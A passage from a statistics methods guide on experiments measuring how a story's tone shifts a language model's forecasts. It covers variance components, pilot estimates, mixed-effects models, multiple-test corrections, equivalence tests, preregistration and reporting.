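The standard error determines the smallest effect that the experiment can reliably detect. A result is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 percent of experiments to get that far, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors away, which makes 2.8 in total. (With ten or fewer pairs, the multiplier is closer to 3.)

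| Pairs | Questions | Repeats | Calls | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 7.1 | 19.8 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.7 | 4.8 points |
| 40 | 25 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.99 | 2.8 points |
| 40 | 25 | 10 | 20,000 | 0.90 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.52 | 1.5 points |

In the design with 40 pairs, making ten times as many calls nearly halves the standard error if the extra calls use new stories and plans, but barely reduces it if they all repeat existing ones.

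An experimenter who cares only about the library plan can treat it as fixed. The variance is then (s_p² + s_pq²)/*P* + 2s_e²/(*PR*), and 40 pairs with 25 repeats give a standard error of 1.1. But if the claim is about building plans in general, the standard error from the same data is 3.2, because the experiment sampled only one plan. According to Messing (discussed below), a 2026 document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a particular benchmark and accuracy on the wider range of questions that the benchmark represents.

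### When repeats are worth paying for

Published studies seem to disagree about how much it helps to ask a model the same question several times. Messing (2026) estimated models' accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Asking each question three times made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of calls on a better mix of questions and wordings. But Wang found that averaging over repeats could make comparisons between models much more precise.

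The two results are compatible because Messing estimated average scores and Wang estimated differences. Questions vary widely in difficulty, so an average score depends heavily on which questions are in the test. Most of that variation cancels in a paired difference, so the randomness of individual answers makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. In the worked example, one combination of pair and question with one repeat has a variance of 250, of which 200 comes from the randomness of individual answers.

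New stories reduce that randomness just as well as repeats do, and they reduce the other terms too. The case for repeats is therefore mainly about cost, since someone has to write every new pair and readers have to rate it. For a single question, the most economical number of repeats is

*R* = s_e/√(s_p² + s_pq²) × √(cost of a pair/cost of a call)

If a pair costs $16 to write and check and a call costs one cent, the best number of repeats is about 62. With 25 questions instead of one, it drops to about four per question, because the questions already provide many answers per story.

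Extra repeats, even cheap ones, are a waste when a model gives nearly the same answer each time. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), several small models rated how true statements were, and their ratings were nearly identical across repeats even at a high temperature. An experimenter who finds this in a pilot can run each prompt once and spend the money saved on more stories.

### Getting the variances from a pilot

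A pilot with 9 pairs, 5 plans and 10 repeats takes 900 calls. Calculating the valence effect for each combination of pair and plan gives a grid of 45 numbers, and simple subtraction then separates the sources of variation:

| Variance in the pilot | Value | What it includes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among repeats of the same prompt | 100 | s_e² | s_e = 10 |
| Left in the grid after removing differences between pairs and between plans | 45 | s_pq² + 2s_e²/10 | s_pq = 5 |
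| Among the nine pair averages | 25 | s_p² + 45/5 | s_p = 4 |
| Among the five plan averages | 14 | s_q² + 45/9 | s_q = 3 |

Pair averages differ partly by chance, so using their variance of 25 as the variance between stories would overstate how much the stories differ. If subtracting the part due to chance gives a negative variance, the usual practice is to set it to zero.

These estimates are rough. With nine pairs, a 95 percent interval for s_p runs from about 1.5 to 9 points. If the true value is 9, the design with 40 pairs and 25 questions can reliably detect only effects of 4.5 points or more, instead of 2.8. Planning for a value well above the estimate is therefore sensible. The pilot's average valence effect is a poor guide to the effect size, because its standard error is about two points.

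Messing does the same calculation with a statistical model, then uses the model to predict the precision of hundreds of designs. In a safety benchmark, moving from one prompt and one judge model to three of each cut the standard error by 49 percent but cost nine times as much. The largest design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats, cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5 percent. Judge choice explained 44 percent of the variance, so a pilot for open-ended answers should include more than one judge.

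Lin also recommends estimating the variances from a pilot on models rather than from studies of people. The sample size should count independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than answers, and for complicated designs it should be set by simulation.

### How the pilot compares with published figures

Haase and colleagues measured these proportions on a creative task. Twelve models suggested uses for a plastic bottle in response to ten versions of the prompt, 100 times each. Software scored the originality of the ideas and counted them:

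| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Originality and the number of ideas call for different designs, although both are measured from the same answers. For a single model, collecting ten answers per prompt instead of one would reduce the variance of the average by about 16 percent for originality and 62 percent for the number of ideas. A pilot that measures the library forecast therefore helps little in planning a study of how many risks the model lists. The figure for prompts may also be too high, because some versions were designed to make the model more creative, for example by giving it a creative persona.

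These percentages also describe how much scores vary, whereas the formula requires an estimate of how much an effect varies. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* is more relevant because it measured differences between models' ratings of humans and of AI. Differences calculated from odd-numbered and even-numbered repeats correlated at 0.98, but differences from separate prompt templates correlated at only 0.53 on average. An effect can therefore look very stable across repeats and still depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

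Estimates of repeat effects can understate how much individual answers vary. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1 percent of the variance in its scores to "pure repeat effects", but these are shifts that affect a whole run of the benchmark. Randomness in individual answers probably accounts for much of the quarter of the variance that the analysis couldn't explain.

The wording of the target task is another source of variation. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four models had five attempts at each question. Using five equivalent wordings instead of repeating one raised the share of questions with at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the share with five right answers by 0.5 to 11.3 points. The library experiment could use three wordings of the request for a forecast, each in both conditions.

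Rewordings of a question don't count as new questions. *Brittlebench* (2026) nests them within the original question, so its analysis compares rewordings of the same question with one another before comparing questions. Żatuchin (2026), in *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, separates repeats, paraphrases, models and languages when measuring how often models recommend a brand, and uses the results to decide how to allocate further calls.

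### From paired differences to a mixed-effects model

The simplest analysis of the main experiment uses the same kind of grid as the pilot. The average of all the valence effects in the grid is the estimate, and its variance is

(variance of pair averages)/*P* + (variance of question averages)/*Q* − (variance left in the grid)/(*PQ*)

Subtracting the third term is necessary because the first two both include the leftover variation. With 40 pairs, 25 questions and one repeat, typical values would give 25/40 + 14.6/25 − 225/1,000 ≈ 0.985, and its square root is again the standard error of 0.99. If the average effect is −3.1 points, the 95 percent interval runs from about −5.1 to −1.1.

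An ordinary paired test would treat the 1,000 differences in the grid as independent and give a standard error of 0.5. Pairing does not make them independent, because all 25 differences for one story share that story's peculiarities. The test would therefore produce a significant result about 32 percent of the time even with no true average effect.

A mixed-effects model gives much the same answer as the grid and copes better with missing forecasts or unequal numbers of repeats. It estimates the average effect together with the amount by which the effect varies. For pair *p* and question *q*, the equation is

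forecast = *m* + *A*_p + *B*_q + *C*_pq + (*v* + *a*_p + *b*_q + *c*_pq) × *x* + *e*

where *x* is +½ after the gloomy story and −½ after the cheerful one. Outside the brackets, *m* is the overall average, and the capital letters allow some stories, plans and combinations to have higher forecasts whatever the tone. Inside the brackets, *v* is the average valence effect and the small letters allow the effect itself to vary. Their standard deviations are s_p, s_q and s_pq, and *e* is the random variation between repeats, with standard deviation s_e.

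In the statistical language R, with the lme4 package, the model is

`lmer(forecast ~ x + (1 + x | pair) + (1 + x | question) + (1 + x | pair:question))`

With only one repeat, the software can't separate *c*_pq from *e*, so the last part of the code becomes `(1 | pair:question)`. A logistic version of the model is more suitable for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether to book the opening ceremony.

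The easiest mistake here is to leave out the small-letter terms, which let the effect of tone vary between items. A model with only the capital-letter terms allows for the bridge being a worse prospect than the playground but assumes that tone affects both equally, which makes the standard error too small. Lin's sample code contains only the capital-letter terms, though Lin advises adding the small-letter ones when each item appears in every condition, as it does here.

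A cluster bootstrap can check the result with fewer assumptions. A program draws 40 pairs at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and does the same with the 25 questions. It calculates the average valence effect for the resulting combinations, then repeats the process 5,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the averages form the interval. The program must draw whole pairs and whole questions, because drawing individual forecasts would wrongly treat them as independent. With two sets of clusters, the method tends to overstate the uncertainty. In this example, it would give a standard error of about 1.2 instead of 0.99.

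The experimenter can also test the whole analysis on data with no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison of two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be an error. For the library, the experimenter could collect two sets of forecasts after the cheerful stories and label one of them "gloomy". If the analysis often finds a valence effect in such data, it contains a mistake. This test catches coding errors and careless handling of repeats, but it can't show whether the stories are representative, since both sets use the same ones.

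*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that can do some of this analysis. It takes a table of per-question results and returns paired tests, clustered standard errors and corrections for multiple tests. The paper cites a 2024 guide in which Evan Miller reports that standard errors can be more than three times as large as usual when they account for repeated sampling of the same item.

### Comparing a handful of models

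Stories and plans are samples from a large supply, and the experimenter wants conclusions about the whole supply. But researchers usually choose three or four models for a reason, such as popularity, and several may come from the same company. Messing therefore treats models as fixed, so the conclusions apply only to those models. Lin considers results from fewer than five models essentially descriptive, and suggests about 20 for an analysis that treats models as a sample.

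It is best to report each model's valence effect separately and to run the same stories and plans on every model. Suppose one model has an effect of −3.1 points, with an interval from −5.1 to −1.1, and another has an effect of −1.4, with an interval from −3.4 to 0.6. Only the first effect is significant, but that doesn't show that the models differ. To test whether they do, the experimenter subtracts one model's grid from the other's and calculates an interval for the difference. Averaging the two effects would give −2.3, but that figure depends on which models happened to be in the study.

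### Correcting for several tests

One primary outcome needs no correction. If the experimenter has good reason to test three, the Holm procedure keeps the chance of any false positive at 5 percent or less. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. Here are invented results:

| Outcome | p-value | Holm limit | Result |
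|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.004 | 0.017 | Significant |
| Share of assessments that conclude "late" | 0.020 | 0.025 | Significant |
| Decision to book the ceremony | 0.030 | 0.050 | Significant |

The older Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.017, so only the forecast would pass. Bonferroni is still useful when there are many tests and false positives would be harmful. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested models' preferences for features of names and numbers, such as starting with a vowel. They ran 183 tests, so a result needed a p-value below about 0.0003. They counted each pair of items as one observation, even though they compared it up to 100 times, in two orders and 50 wordings.

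For a limited set of exploratory tests, Lin suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With 20 tests and a rate of 5 percent, a single p-value on its own counts as significant only if it is below 0.0025, but if five p-values are below 0.0125, all five count. When the exploration has no fixed limit, Lin recommends reporting estimates and intervals without calling anything significant.

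### Reporting a null result

The equivalence test used earlier to check whether passages match can also show whether a non-significant valence effect is small or just imprecisely measured. The tolerance is now a threshold for the smallest effect that would matter. Here are four invented results with a threshold of three points:

| Design | Average effect | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
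| 1 pair, 1 question | −0.4 | −12.1 to 11.3 | Inconclusive |
| 40 pairs, 25 questions | −0.4 | −2.0 to 1.2 | Any average effect is under three points |
| 40 pairs, 25 questions | −2.4 | −4.0 to −0.8 | A real effect, which may or may not reach three points |
| 100 pairs, 100 questions | −1.8 | −2.7 to −0.9 | A real effect of under three points |

The first two rows have the same average but opposite implications. In practice, an experimenter with only one pair couldn't calculate that interval from the data, because a single pair doesn't show how much pairs differ. An interval calculated from the repeats alone would run from −1.1 to 0.3, which would seem to prove that tone has no important effect.

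An equivalence test needs its own power calculation. If the true effect is zero, the threshold must be at least about 2.9 standard errors for the test to have an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence. The design with 40 pairs and 25 questions is therefore large enough for a threshold of three points, but not two.

The threshold should depend on how people will use the forecast. If the town would act the same on a forecast of 60 percent as on one of 57, a threshold of three points is reasonable. Another option is to use the typical shift from harmlessly rewording the question, on the grounds that nobody worries about smaller effects. In a written plan, Chandramouli and Gernand set a ten-point threshold for framing effects and required the whole 95 percent interval to fall inside it, which is stricter than usual. They acknowledge that their intervals mainly reflect variation between repeated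 runs, so a result inside the threshold applies to their scenarios and may not hold for new ones.

The average effect can also be small when individual effects are large in both directions. With an average of −0.4 and the variances in the worked example, a new story before a new plan would usually have a true effect between −14 and +13 points. A report that tone has no important effect on average should therefore include s_p, s_q and s_pq. Joshi and colleagues could rule out all but a tiny average difference in accuracy because they had thousands of paired trials, and few experiments on judgement have had nearly as many.

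### What to fix in advance and what to publish

An experimenter can rerun a model study in an afternoon with a different prompt, temperature or exclusion rule, and then report the version that worked. Messing cites a study of text labelling by language models in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68 percent of the significant effects. For this reason, Lin regards preregistration as essential. Lin's workflow for research on language models has six stages, which fit the library experiment as follows:

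| Stage | In the library experiment |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the goal | Describe how tone changes a model's forecasts, without claiming that the model has moods or represents human readers |
| 2. Validate the measure | Check that forecasts are reasonably consistent across repeats and across rewordings of the request |
| 3. Design the experiment | Fix the pairs, plans, sample size, primary outcome and planned tests |
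| 4. Run and document it | Follow the plan, and record the model, the settings and any departures |
| 5. Analyse the results | Allow for shared stories and plans, and try other reasonable settings |
| 6. Report and rethink | Limit the claim to what the study covered, and rename or redefine any measure that failed its checks |

Lin's workflow allows experimenters to return to earlier steps. If a forecast in stage 2 is unreliable, they go back and rewrite the question. To reconcile this with preregistration, Lin suggests first registering the plan for developing and checking the materials, then registering the final experiment once the materials are ready.

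The second registration should contain every passage and plan, the numbers of pairs, questions and repeats, the exact model version and settings, the primary outcome, the equivalence threshold and the analysis code. It should also state which answers the experimenter will exclude and how the analysis will treat refusals. The experimenter can easily test the code beforehand on invented data.

The plan also needs a stopping rule. An experimenter who tests for significance after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as the result is significant, has about a 14 percent chance of a false positive instead of 5 percent. Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is much safer, because the interval's width doesn't depend on whether the effect is near zero. For measuring a model's typical score, Lin gives the example of sampling until the 95 percent interval is within 0.2 points either way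 on a five-point scale. In a valence experiment, the interval must reflect the differences between stories and plans. Otherwise, a few hundred repeats of one prompt would satisfy the rule.

The program should send the cheerful and gloomy prompts in random order. If it sends all the cheerful ones on Monday and all the gloomy ones on Tuesday, an unannounced model update in between could look like a valence effect. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) warns that such changes resemble random noise but are systematic, so researchers have to test for them. Lin points out that some software between the experimenter and the model stores replies and returns the same one when it receives an identical prompt, so a thousand repeats could all be copies of one answer.

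Afterwards, other researchers need enough material to check the work without access to the same model. Nobody can count on regenerating the original answers, partly because of silent updates and the way some models route text through different parts of the network, as Oswald, Pérignon and colleagues note. A useful publication therefore includes:

- the exact model version (a name such as "GPT-4" can refer to different versions over time), the provider and the dates of collection
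- the temperature and all other settings, including whether reasoning was on
- every passage and plan, and the full prompts exactly as the program sent them
- the complete raw answers, with refusals and failed calls
- the exclusions, with reasons and numbers for each condition
- the ratings from the manipulation check
- the analysis code and any departures from the registered plan

When a choice has several defensible options, the experimenter can report the result under each one. Crainic, Yee and Koh did this for simulated survey answers in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, varying the model, persona, framing, temperature and other details to produce 2,592 combinations. A valence study could do the same on a smaller scale by showing the effect for every combination of two temperatures, two ways of handling refusals and three wordings of the forecast question, which gives 12 results. If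 the effect is near −3 in all of them, it depends little on which combination the experimenter preferred.

Lin also recommends disclosing prompts that the experimenter tried and abandoned. Dropping a story because readers found it confusing is harmless, but someone who tries 100 pairs of stories and keeps the 40 that move the forecast most will find a valence effect whether or not one exists.
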